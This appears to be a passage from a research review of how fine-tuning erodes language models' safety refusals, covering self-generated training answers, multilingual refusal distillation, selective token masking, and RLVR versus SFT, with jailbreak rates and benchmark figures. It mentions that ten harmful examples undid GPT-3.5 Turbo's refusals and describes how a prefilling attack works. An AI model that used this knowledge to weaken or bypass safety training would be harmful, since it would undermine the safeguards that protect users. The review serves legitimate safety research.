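Training a model on answers it wrote without seeing reference answers should teach it almost nothing. If the distribution gap is what erodes refusals, this training should also leave them almost intact. Fraser and colleagues tried this in 2025 as a control in a larger study of how much safety scores vary. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, discarded the answers, had Llama-3.2-1B answer every question unaided, and then fine-tuned the same model on its own answers.

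The rest of the procedure matched their runs on the original answers. They had randomly cut Alpaca to the size of Dolly, so each dataset had 14,624 pairs. Neither contained safety-related questions. They trained with LoRA for five epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64, or about 230 weight updates per epoch. To save memory, they loaded the model with 4-bit quantisation, which stores each weight at low precision. They repeated every run with five random seeds. To score a model, they sent it the 440 SORRY-Bench requests at temperature 0.7 and used the benchmark's judge model to count how many it fulfilled.

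On both sets of questions, the models trained on their own answers complied with far fewer harmful requests than the models trained on the original answers. With Dolly's questions, the model trained on its own answers complied less often after one epoch than before fine-tuning, and slightly more often than before fine-tuning after further training. Fraser and colleagues publish these results as curves, without exact figures. After four epochs on Dolly's original answers, the same model complied with 73% to 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed.

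That nine-point spread is a reason not to read much into the dip and later rise, both of which are small. Scores also varied between repeated tests of a single model at temperature 0.7, generally more after fine-tuning than before. If the dip is real, one possible cause is that the model wrote its training answers at a low temperature. Training on those answers would make its behaviour at 0.7 more like its behaviour at 0, and Fraser and colleagues found that their Llama models were less harmful on average at 0 than at 0.7. They do not report the temperature they used to generate the training answers, so this is a guess. Training on answers sampled at temperature 1 would test it.

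### What the control rules out

The two sets of runs used the same questions, LoRA settings, quantisation, optimiser and number of updates, so the difference in compliance must come from the answers. Quantisation, LoRA and training itself therefore cannot explain the whole effect.

Fraser and colleagues also relate the damage to the "newness" of the content. They reason that the model was already familiar with general question-answering, so it had little new to learn, but that the answers could still differ from its training data in content or format. They did not measure perplexity or KL divergence. The original answers differed from the model's own in wording, length, layout and facts, so the control's results fit the distribution-gap explanation but also most other explanations in which the answers cause the damage.

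One of those differences may matter more than its share of the text suggests. A safety-trained model sometimes refuses a harmless question that sounds dangerous. If the model writes its own training answers, its answer to that question is a refusal, which training then reinforces. The original dataset gives a helpful answer instead, so training pushes the model from refusing to complying. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) isolates this case by rewriting harmless instructions until the model is more likely to refuse them, then pairing them with their original harmless answers. Training on these pairs substantially weakened safety in three models, on three benchmarks, with no harmful examples in the data. These answers are also improbable for the model, but the improbability is concentrated where the model decides whether to refuse, so average perplexity over a whole dataset would hardly reflect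 it.

The format of the training data also matters. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, fine-tuned small assistants on Dolly's original answers, with or without the special markers that a chat model expects around each user question. They then tested every model with the markers. Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, had a SORRY-Bench compliance rate of 16.0% before fine-tuning, 28.7% after training without the markers and 53.2% after training with them. Less of the change seems to carry over when a model is trained in a different format from the one people use it in.

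Budathoki and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher model. Half of the training signal came from Dolly's answers and half from the word probabilities of a larger model in the same family. Gemma's compliance rate with the markers was 51.4%, about the same as without the teacher.

A more basic limit of the control is that a model trained on its own unaided answers learns no new task, so it would be surprising if it lost its refusals or anything else. The experiment shows that the procedure is harmless when there is nothing to learn. Experiments with rewritten targets address whether a model can learn something and stay safe.

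### Whether the model had refusals to lose

It is also unclear which models Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned. They describe their two open models as instruction-tuned, but their links for both lead to models without "Instruct" in the name. The footnote for the smaller one links to Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, which NVIDIA's software catalogue lists separately from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The version without "Instruct" is a base model, which has had pretraining but no assistant training.

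If the links are right, the results have a different explanation. A base model often rambles when it receives a harmful request, and the judge counts rambling as a failure to fulfil the request. Training on Dolly's answers would then teach the model to answer questions, including harmful ones, so compliance would rise because the model had become more competent. Training on its own rambling answers would not teach it this. The curves would look the same even though neither kind of training had removed any refusals.

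The size of the numbers suggests the same thing. Budathoki and colleagues state that they used Instruct models. Their Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fulfilled 26.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests before training on Dolly and 28.7% after it, with the chat markers. The highest rate for any of their three students was Gemma's 53.2%, well below 73%. The models and training settings differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, and the footnotes may be wrong.

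Three of the four researchers later worked on a follow-up, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), which explicitly states that it started from instruction-tuned chat models but doesn't repeat the control. It found that competence and safety are also easy to confuse in the opposite direction. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen models answered harmful requests with single letters, and the judge marked many of those letters as unsafe. For the one-billion-parameter Llama trained on Alpaca, compliance rose between the first and fifth epochs while a second judge's measure of harmfulness fell.

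The damage from original answers does occur in larger models that certainly refused harmful requests before fine-tuning. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on Dolly for one epoch, at a learning rate 25 times higher than in the control, and then testing them on the HEx-PHI requests. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.30, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 0.20 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 0.22, all substantially higher than before training. The comparison still lacks an experiment that trains models of this kind on their own answers to the same questions.

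### Training on a safer model's refusals

Harmless questions are an indirect way to test refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, instead trained on harmful requests, with answers from a model that handled them better. Many models refuse a dangerous request in English but fulfil it in Swahili, and the researchers wanted to fix this known weakness.

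The study used OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher and collected its replies to about 28,000 prompts from XSafety, a set of prompts in ten languages covering 14 kinds of safety problem. Three student models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, were trained on these replies with LoRA for two epochs. They were then tested on MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages, including Swahili and Javanese, which were not in the training data. GPT-4o labelled each response safe, unsafe or invalid (gibberish or beside the point). The jailbreak rate is the share of unsafe responses, and o1-mini's own rate was 3.1%.

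| Student | Jailbreak rate before | After training, main run | After training, mean of repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 12.4% (4 runs) |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 19.7% (5 runs) |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.6% (5 runs) |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 3.2% | 11.6% | not reported |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 4.8% | 11.6% | not reported |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 7.7% | not reported |

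Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method systematically degrades safety. This is true for Gemma, whose rate quadrupled. LoRA did not cause the increase, since training all of Gemma-2-2B-IT's weights instead gave a rate of 19.8%.

The claim doesn't hold for Llama-3. Three of its four runs ended below the starting rate, and the mean of all four is 12.4%, although the paper gives 12.73%. The average share of safe answers fell from 77.3% to 73.4% because Llama-3 became less coherent and gave more invalid answers, but it became no easier to jailbreak.

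Qwen3-8B's unsafe share did rise, but partly because the model learned to produce more usable Swahili, some of it harmful. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid. Training lowered that share by about ten points, and the unsafe share rose by a similar amount.

### Three proposed causes

Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that compound one another: "boundary" answers in the training data, amplification of the teacher's own weaknesses, and catastrophic forgetting. They did not measure how likely any student model was to write o1-mini's answers itself, and they did not train a student on its own refusals.

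Boundary answers are technically safe replies that engage closely with a dangerous subject. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini condemned the regime but discussed motorways and unemployment at some length. After training, Gemma answered the same question with a list of his ideas and their appeal. Zhang and colleagues had another model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, sort all the teacher's answers, and it classed 57.2% as simple refusals, 33.1% as boundary answers and 9.7% as neither. When they trained the students on the simple refusals only, Llama-3's jailbreak rate fell from 12.5% to 5.9% and Qwen3-8B's from 5.7% to 4.0%, but Gemma-2-2B-IT's still rose from 5.0% to 12.0%.

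This is the only one of the three causes that they tested. o1-mini wrote the simple refusals too, so targets from another model can evidently make a student safer. But the filter changed several things at once. It removed 43% of the training examples, among them the whole "neither" class, which by definition included answers that complied with the harmful request. It probably also narrowed the distribution gap, because the students already wrote many short, formulaic refusals, whereas a two-billion-parameter model would seldom produce a careful essay on a delicate subject. Computing the perplexity of the two groups of answers under each student would take one pass over the data and would show whether the boundary answers were also the improbable ones.

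The amplification of the teacher's weaknesses may have a simpler explanation. If o1-mini gave unsafe answers as often on XSafety as it did on MultiJail, about 870 of the training answers would have been unsafe. Qi and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples, whereas Gemma's training data also included tens of thousands of safe answers, which would have counteracted the unsafe ones. Some of Gemma's loss of safety could therefore come from unintended harmful fine-tuning, without any special amplifying process or distribution gap.

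Catastrophic forgetting is a name for the outcome, and the distribution gap is one explanation of how it comes about, so the two are not rivals. The main evidence for forgetting is that accuracy on GSM8K fell in every student, for example from 70.4% to 62.6% in Llama-3. After the filter, Llama-3's accuracy was still low, at 61.5%, but its refusals improved. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which one quantity drives both losses. Safety in these runs seems to have depended on how harmful requests were answered in the training data, while arithmetic got worse with or without the filter.

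### The same prompts with a different teacher

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, come close to making the missing comparison. They also trained on XSafety prompts (in four of its languages) and tested on MultiJail, and their four models included Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In one condition, they trained the models on answers from GPT-4o, which they had told to refuse unsafe requests politely and explain why.

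In another condition, the model was trained to match the output of a frozen copy of itself. The copy received each request in both English and another language, such as Bengali, and was instructed to reason in English before replying in the other language. The model received only the non-English version. Because the copy was much better at refusing in English, this training carried its English refusals over to the other language.

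The failure rate below counts both unsafe and invalid answers. The knowledge score is the average accuracy on MMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 15 languages.

| Starting model | Failure rate: before, GPT-4o's answers, own copy's answers | Knowledge: before, GPT-4o's answers, own copy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 22.0, 26.0, 8.9 | 32.1, 24.0, 31.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 21.2, 8.5, 2.9 | 48.2, 17.7, 46.6 |
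| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.3, 15.6, 10.4 | 58.3, 50.6, 58.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7, 17.1, 9.9 | 64.7, 59.2, 66.9 |

Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers made three of the four models safer, so text from another source does not always erode safety when it consists of refusals. The contrast with o1-mini's answers is sharpest for Llama-3. With invalid answers counted in both studies, fine-tuning on o1-mini's answers raised Llama-3's average failure rate from 22.7% to 26.6%, while fine-tuning on GPT-4o's lowered it from 21.2% to 8.5%. The studies used different training settings, but the most likely reason for the contrast is that GPT-4o was instructed to refuse and o1-mini was not.

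Training on the model's own answers still gave better results in every row and reduced its knowledge far less. Llama-3's score after training on GPT-4o's answers is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so it had probably stopped consistently answering in the required form as well as lost some knowledge. The distillation also matched the copy's probabilities for every word and gave extra weight to the words that mattered most for safety, so the conditions differ in more than the source of the answers. Removing the extra weighting raised the failure rates only a little, to between 4.6% and 13.3%, and each was still lower than the rate after training on GPT-4o's answers.

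*ThinkSafe* reports a similar split for models that reason at length before answering. Training on answers from another model family occasionally improved safety, by 25.3% in one case, but lowered reasoning ability in every pairing.

Another condition Qin and colleagues tried shows that sampling the training text from the model itself is not enough. Llama-3 wrote the text and the frozen copy scored it word by word, but the copy saw a ready-made refusal instead of the English request. The failure rate was 11.6%, compared with 2.0% when the copy saw the English request and the instruction to reason. Llama-3's knowledge score fell to 18.6, almost as low as after training directly on GPT-4o's answers.

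## Masking the improbable words

Rewritten targets and a model's own answers differ from the reference answers in more than their probability, so comparing the effects of training on them cannot show that improbable words reduced safety. Wu and colleagues, who had re-run the rewriting method on newer models, wanted to lower the perplexity of the training text without replacing it, so they kept the reference answers unchanged and left the most improbable words out of the loss.

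In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) had already credited part of the advantage of model-written answers to their predictability, which they called "familiarity" and measured by perplexity. In one experiment, they had Mistral-7B-Instruct restyle human answers to look like its own, giving it two correct model-written responses as examples. The model had five attempts at each problem, and they dropped problems it never got right. Training on the restyled answers gave better results than training on the human answers to the same problems. Matching the problems was a useful precaution, but the text still differed between the two runs.

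Wu and colleagues began by measuring the gap. They took reference answers from MBPP and MATH, had Llama 3 8B Instruct rewrite them, and also had it write answers unaided. For the unaided answers, they sampled many responses to each problem, for example 32, at temperature 0.7 and kept the ones that passed the test programs or reached the correct final result. The average perplexities under Llama 3 were:

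| Source of the answers | MBPP | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 4.83 | 2.45 |
| Reference answers rewritten by Llama 3 | 1.69 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3's own answers | 1.16 | 1.34 |

The rewritten MATH answers varied far more in perplexity than the reference answers (a variance of 9.28 against 0.81), so a few must have been very improbable. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model hallucinating as it rewrote.

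They then trained Llama 3 on MBPP answers from several other models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B. Answers with higher perplexity tended to do more damage to skills that were not being trained. Whether the answers were correct mattered much less. When they trained Llama 3 on its own answers, its accuracy on GSM8K was between 77.0% and 77.8% whether all, three quarters or none of those answers were correct. After training on the reference answers, all of them correct, its accuracy was 18.5%.

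### How the masking works

The method is called Selective Token Masking, and it has four steps.

1. Run the starting model over each reference answer and record the probability $p_0$ that it gives to every word, given the prompt and the words before it.
2. Convert each probability to a perplexity. For a single word, the average in the perplexity formula has only one term, so the perplexity is $e^{-\log p_0} = 1/p_0$.
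3. Mark every word whose perplexity is above 2.5, which means every word with a probability below 0.4.
4. Fine-tune on the reference answers in the usual way, but leave the marked words out of the loss.

With $m_t = 0$ for a marked word and $m_t = 1$ for any other, the loss becomes

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

(The perplexity formula printed in the paper averages the probabilities instead of their logarithms, which would make every perplexity negative. The published figures are all above 1, so they fit the standard formula.)

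The words in the earlier four-word target had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.9. The third word has a perplexity of 20, so masking with a threshold of 2.5 removes it from the loss. The total push on the target words' scores then falls from 1.35 to 0.4. At this threshold, no word left in the loss starts training with a push above 0.6.

The model still reads a masked word when it trains on the words that follow, so it practises continuing from the improbable word without learning to produce it. This could matter for refusals. Suppose the starting model would refuse a harmless question that sounds dangerous, but the reference answer in the training data opens with "Sure". Masking removes "Sure" from the loss but keeps most of the helpful words after it, because they are probable once "Sure" is there. The model therefore practises continuing after "Sure", which is the behaviour that a prefilling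 attack exploits.

At the 2.5 threshold, masking removes roughly 20% to 24% of the words in most runs. Scoring a dataset took 4.5 to 8 minutes of GPU time, while generating and checking the model's own answers took 12 hours to more than two days.

### What masking did to other skills

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA and scored the models the same way as in their rewriting test. For a model trained on MBPP, the other skills tested were mathematics, school arithmetic, science questions and database queries.

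| Starting model | Training data | Other skills, reference answers | Other skills, own answers | Other skills, masked | Trained skill, own answers | Trained skill, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MBPP | −38.2% | −8.1% | +0.4% | +5.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | MATH | −36.7% | −1.7% | −2.9% | +9.1% | +7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | MBPP | −34.7% | +3.1% | −0.2% | +1.6% | +3.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | −14.1% | +0.3% | −0.3% | +9.6% | +6.4% |

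Masking did about as well as training on the model's own answers and better than rewriting in all four runs. It is also the cleaner comparison because the masked run used all 374 MBPP training problems with the human text intact. Llama 3 produced usable answers to only 213 of them, presumably the easier ones, so training on its own answers also meant training on an easier set.

The trained skill improved only a little. Llama 3's score on MBPP rose from 59.3% to 61.1%, and Gemma's did not change. This may be a built-in limitation of the method. If a model doesn't know a fact, the words that state it are improbable for that model, and masking would remove them from training. MBPP and MATH exercise skills the models already had, so invented facts, which *MixSD* used, would be a harder test.

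Wu and colleagues ran two controls to test whether masking works simply because the model trains on fewer words. One masked a random quarter of the words, and the other masked the quarter with the lowest perplexity. The figures are again the average change in other skills after training on MBPP.

| Words left out of the loss | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −38.2% | −34.7% |
| The most improbable | +0.4% | −0.2% |
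| A random quarter | −8.6% | −40.4% |
| The most probable quarter | −7.9% | −33.0% |

The Llama 3 results match the predictions of the distribution-gap explanation. Masking the most probable words leaves every improbable one in place, and the damage stayed the same. Masking at random removes only about a quarter of the improbable words, and that didn't reduce the damage either.

Gemma's results are harder to explain, because either control prevented more than three quarters of the damage even though most or all of the improbable words still counted toward the training loss. Gemma's collapse seems to have depended on training details that have little to do with which words were improbable. Results with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the direction and size of the weights separately, support this. With the same reference answers and no masking, DoRA reduced the decline in other skills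 to 8.5% for Gemma and 1.9% for Llama 3. Improbable words evidently cause this kind of forgetting only under some training recipes.

Chance may also explain some of the odd results. The change in Gemma's MBPP score after ordinary fine-tuning appears as −21.8%, −25.2% and −15.5% in different tables of the paper, apparently for the same setup, so differences of ten points between single runs are not surprising.

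Most of the damage to Gemma came from a small number of very improbable words. Raising the threshold to 1,000 masks only the 6.3% of words with a probability below one in a thousand, and masking these reduced the loss in other skills from 38.2% to 2.9%. (For Llama 3, the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for what looks like the same sweep.) Scoring the words with the larger Gemma 2 9B worked less well, with a loss of 3.8%. Wu and colleagues suggest that some words are improbable for the smaller model but not for the larger one, and so go unmasked. If so, the damage depends on how improbable the text is for the particular model being trained.

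Wu and colleagues attribute the protection to a smaller update. They measured the LoRA correction by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For Llama 3 on MBPP, the norm was 17.75 after training on the reference answers, 7.31 on rewritten answers, 6.53 on the model's own answers and 0.55 with masking. That ordering fits their explanation, but Gemma's does not. Its correction was slightly larger after rewritten answers (5.78) than after reference answers (5.69), but other skills fell by only 3.2% after rewritten answers, compared with 38.2% after reference answers. When Wu and colleagues used standard regularisation to hold Llama 3's correction between 0.54 and 0.75, with the improbable words still in the loss, other skills fell by between 3.5% and 11.2%. Weight change is a rival to the explanation based on improbable words, but these runs count against its simplest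 form, in which the size of the change determines the damage.

### Refusals after training on improbable code

Besides skills, Wu and colleagues tested refusals, in an appendix, and found almost no change. They sent the AdvBench requests to models trained on MBPP and had GPT-4.1 judge whether each answer was a refusal and, if not, whether it was harmful. Gemma 2 2B refused 512 of the 520 requests (98.46%) before training, 514 (98.84%) after ordinary fine-tuning and 513 (98.65%) after masked fine-tuning. Llama 3 refused 97.69% before training. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on code had very little influence on the safety of either model.

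This appears to count against the claim that a distribution gap erodes safety. The MBPP reference answers had the highest perplexity of anything Wu and colleagues measured, and ordinary training on them lowered Gemma's score on other skills by more than a third. If training on improbable targets weakened everything the model had learned, it should have weakened its refusals too.

However, there is serious doubt about whether training had changed the models used in the refusal test very much. Beside the refusal rates, the paper lists the change in the models' other skills, which after ordinary fine-tuning is −1.7% for Gemma and −1.6% for Llama 3. In the main experiments, the changes were −38.2% and −34.7%. Wu and colleagues had also trained Llama 3 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, 200 times lower than in the main experiments, and its other skills changed by exactly −1.6%. The paper gives no learning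 rate for the refusal test, but Wu and colleagues write of "huge forgetting" in connection with it, which suggests they believed the models had changed a lot. If the models had barely changed, the null result is not evidence about the effect of the distribution gap.

Even if they were the damaged ones, some of the damage may have been a lost answer format rather than lost ability. Llama 3's drop of 34.7% is an average of four tests, and the largest fall by far was on GSM8K, from 72.6% to 18.5%. The scoring program for that test looks for a particular marker followed by the final number. A model that has just learned to answer with bare code could easily stop writing the marker while still being able to do the arithmetic. Mistral 7B Instruct fell from 31.7% to exactly 0% on GSM8K after ordinary training on MATH, which a lost answer format explains much better than lost arithmetic does.

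Wu and colleagues tested instruction-following at the higher learning rate, and the results add to the impression that the damage was narrow. Gemma's score rose from 57.6% to 60.2%, while Llama 3's fell from 73.7% to 68.8%. Refusing a request for a bomb recipe requires no marker or particular layout, so a model could do much worse on the skill tests and still refuse.

On that reading, training on targets the model would not have written damages the habits that those targets contradict. Python functions written in answer to programming problems contradict how the model usually sets out a solution, but they have little bearing on whether it should help with a dangerous request. The general questions in Dolly and Alpaca bear more on that decision, since they are ordinary prose requests, some of which a cautious model might decline. This is a conjecture, but it is consistent with Yang and colleagues'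 results, in which programming and function-call datasets did far less damage to Llama-2's refusals than Dolly did.

The test was also weak. MBPP has only 374 training problems, and nobody tested the MATH-trained models. The requests included no jailbreaks, and testing with plain requests can miss most of the harm, as it did when Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2 on GSM8K.

The experiment also cannot show whether masking protects refusals, because ordinary training had not damaged them. Wu and colleagues did not run the more informative test, which would mask the improbable words in data known to erode refusals, such as Dolly's answers, and leave the rest of the text as people wrote it. That would separate improbability from the other things that rewriting changes. If refusals survived, it would be the best evidence so far that the damage comes from the gap between the training text and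 what the model would have written. If they eroded as fast as before, the advantage of rewriting would have to come from something else in the rewritten text.

### Other rules for choosing the words

Later work also attributes most of the harm to a minority of words but disagrees about which words they are. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that perplexity lumps together two situations. Suppose the target word has a probability of 0.05. If the model gives the other 0.95 to a single rival word, it is nearly certain and the target contradicts it. If the model instead spreads its probability evenly over twenty words, including the target, then the target is just one of many reasonable options. The target's perplexity is 20 in both cases, so Selective Token Masking would drop it in both. But the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how spread out the probabilities are,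 is about 0.2 in the first case and 3.0 in the second.

The paper calls the first kind of word a "confident conflict" and identifies such words as the main cause of catastrophic forgetting. They form a more prominent cluster in ordinary fine-tuning data than in text the model generates itself. In a pilot experiment, masking the words in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability prevented much of the decline in general abilities. The full method uses entropy to scale each word's contribution to the training loss.

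The distinction could matter for refusals, because a well-trained refusal is a confident prediction. The training pairs in *Safety Offset Learning* probably produce a conflict between that prediction and the training text at the first word. Masking by either perplexity or entropy would remove that word. The evidence in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* concerns general abilities, though, so applying it to safety is an extrapolation.

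Two other papers from 2026 choose words by their connection to safety rather than their probability. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses the same masked loss, but first scores every word in the training answers by how much it degrades safety. It then ranks the words across the whole dataset and masks a fixed fraction with the highest scores, so an answer full of risky words can lose most of them, while a harmless one loses none. The paper argues that this balances safety and usefulness better than throwing out whole examples, since even an example that looks benign may contain a few damaging words.

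*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) identifies words that matter for refusing instead of words that do harm. Its method compares the probabilities that a safety-trained model and its base model give to every word in the vocabulary at each position when run on harmful questions. It adds up the differences over positions and questions to score each word, and calls the highest-scoring words "safety tokens". During fine-tuning, it holds the model's confidence in these words steady and lets the rest of the model's behaviour adapt.

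If refusals depend on a few words like these, fine-tuning on the MBPP answers could leave the safety tokens unaffected even if the answers are highly improbable. Masking by perplexity would then protect refusals only to the extent that the improbable words are also the safety-relevant ones.

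## Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own fresh attempts instead of on a fixed answer with the improbable words masked out. If refusals erode because the training text differs from what the model would write, this kind of training should largely preserve them.

The relevant version here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is used for tasks where a program can check the result. For example, an attempt at a mathematics problem earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In the most common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and multiplies the answer's ordinary SFT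 gradient by the result. This makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

In the three-word example from the first section, the model opens with its three words at probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Suppose only the third word leads to a correct answer. SFT on a target that opens with that word pushes the scores by (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9). Under reinforcement learning, the average push on word $i$ is $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$, where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward, which gives (−0.07, −0.02, +0.09). This is a tenth of the SFT push because the model samples the third word one time in ten. Whenever only one answer earns the reward, the expected push is the SFT push multiplied by that answer's current probability, and an answer the model never samples has no effect. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards (0.3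 here), which raises the push to a third of SFT's.

### Verifiable rewards compared with written reasoning

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared eight fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with the models they started from. Six were trained with RLVR, five on mathematics and one, CodeR1, on programming. Cho and colleagues trained three of these themselves and downloaded the others. The remaining two, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B, were trained with SFT on reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions that another model had written.

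The safety test combined five sets of prompts:

- I-BeaverTails, 1,000 varied harmful requests
- I-CoNa, 178 instructions to produce hate speech
- I-PhysicalSafety, 100 unsafe requests about physical dangers
- Q-Harm, 100 harmful questions
- I-Controversial, 40 prompts on polarising topics such as immigration

Two automatic judges scored every answer. One rated harmfulness from 0 to 4, and the other, the HarmBench classifier, gave a yes or no, from which Cho and colleagues calculated a harmfulness rate. They tested the models without the usual chat markers and began each answer with "Let's think step by step." They had trained their own RLVR models in this format, so any damage to those models should have shown up.

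For each prompt, they subtracted the starting model's result from the fine-tuned model's. This paired difference removes the variation caused by some prompts being easier to refuse than others. They then tested whether the average difference was above zero, which would mean fine-tuning had made the models more harmful.

| Training | Change in harmfulness score (95% interval) | Change in harmfulness rate, in points (95% interval) |
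|---|---|---|
| RLVR | −0.019 (−0.040 to 0.006) | −3.2 (−4.1 to −2.3) |
| SFT on reasoning traces | +0.828 (0.784 to 0.871) | +24.8 (22.7 to 26.7) |

Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR maintains safety while improving reasoning, but their results for individual models support a weaker conclusion. The next table shows the change in each model's harmfulness rate, calculated for this report from the published rates with every prompt counted equally. The six RLVR rows average −3.3 points, within a tenth of a point of the published figure. The last column shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition math problems.

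| Starting model | Fine-tuning | Change in harmfulness rate, in points | MATH500 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | −20.4 | 63.6, 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | −8.8 | 63.6, 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | +2.6 | 64.6, 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, programming (GRPO) | +0.6 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | +2.3 | 77.2, 76.2 |
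| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | +4.0 | 81.6, 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, OpenThinker-32B | +15.2 | 81.6, 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, s1.1-32B | +34.3 | 81.6, 91.6 |

The overall decrease comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. It had few refusals to lose, since it fulfilled 62.6% of the BeaverTails requests before any fine-tuning. Its BeaverTails harmfulness score, on a 0-to-4 scale, barely changed afterwards (from 2.90 to 2.86 with GRPO and 2.76 with REINFORCE++, another reinforcement learning algorithm), so its answers may have become less usable rather than safer. The paper is also inconsistent about which model the REINFORCE++ run started from. Its list of models gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but its reasoning results place the run under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and against that model the harmfulness rate would have risen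 by about 25 points. The run's scores are much closer to those of the mathematics model, so the list is probably right and the run belongs in this row.

All four of the other RLVR models became slightly more harmful. The 32B model's rate on BeaverTails rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, well outside the standard errors of about one point. Still, the best comparison in the study is between RLVR and SFT starting from the same safety-trained model. RLVR raised that model's harmfulness rate by 4 points, while SFT raised it by 15 and 34 points.

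The RLVR model had also learned almost nothing. Cho and colleagues trained it on school arithmetic from GSM8K, according to the main text (a table of settings lists the MATH training set instead), and the 32B model could already solve 95.5% of GSM8K's test problems. When every attempt in a group is correct, each reward equals the group average, so GRPO's weights are all zero. After training, the model solved 95.6% of the GSM8K problems and 16.7% of the problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, up from 13.3%. OpenThinker-32B solved 60.0% of the AIME problems and s1.1-32B solved 53.3%. The two RLVR models that clearly improved at mathematics started from base models. CodeR1 started from a safety-trained model and its harmfulness rate hardly changed, but the paper gives no programming score for it, so we can't tell how much it learned.

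### What the theorem covers

Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They treat answering as a choice among a finite set of "token paths", roughly the different ways an answer could go. For a given prompt, the starting model takes path $r$ with probability $p_{\text{ref}}(r)$. The path succeeds at the task with probability $g(r)$ and is safe with probability $s(r)$. RLVR then maximises

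$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training penalises distance from the starting model. The best possible $\pi$ has a known form:

$$p^*(r) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z}$$

with $Z$ chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum is the starting model's own distribution, reweighted towards the paths that succeed. Two paths that succeed equally often keep their original odds. Suppose that in the three-word example the first two words both lead to correct answers and the third never does. With a small $\beta$, the optimum is about (0.78, 0.22, 0), whereas SFT on answers that always open with the second word leads towards (0, 1, 0). SFT imposes one writer's choice even where the model's own choices were fine. Shenfeld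 and colleagues make the same point in *RL's Razor*, where they argue that reinforcement learning favours, among the many ways of solving a new task, those closest to the original model.

The change in safety follows in two steps. Write $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$. Average safety at the optimum is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s\,w]/\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]$, and expanding the numerator gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

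The paper states this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but its proof establishes equality. If success and safety are statistically independent across the starting model's paths, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. If the reward favours harmful paths, the covariance is negative and safety falls. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that on-policy training under a harmful reward destroys a model's safety.

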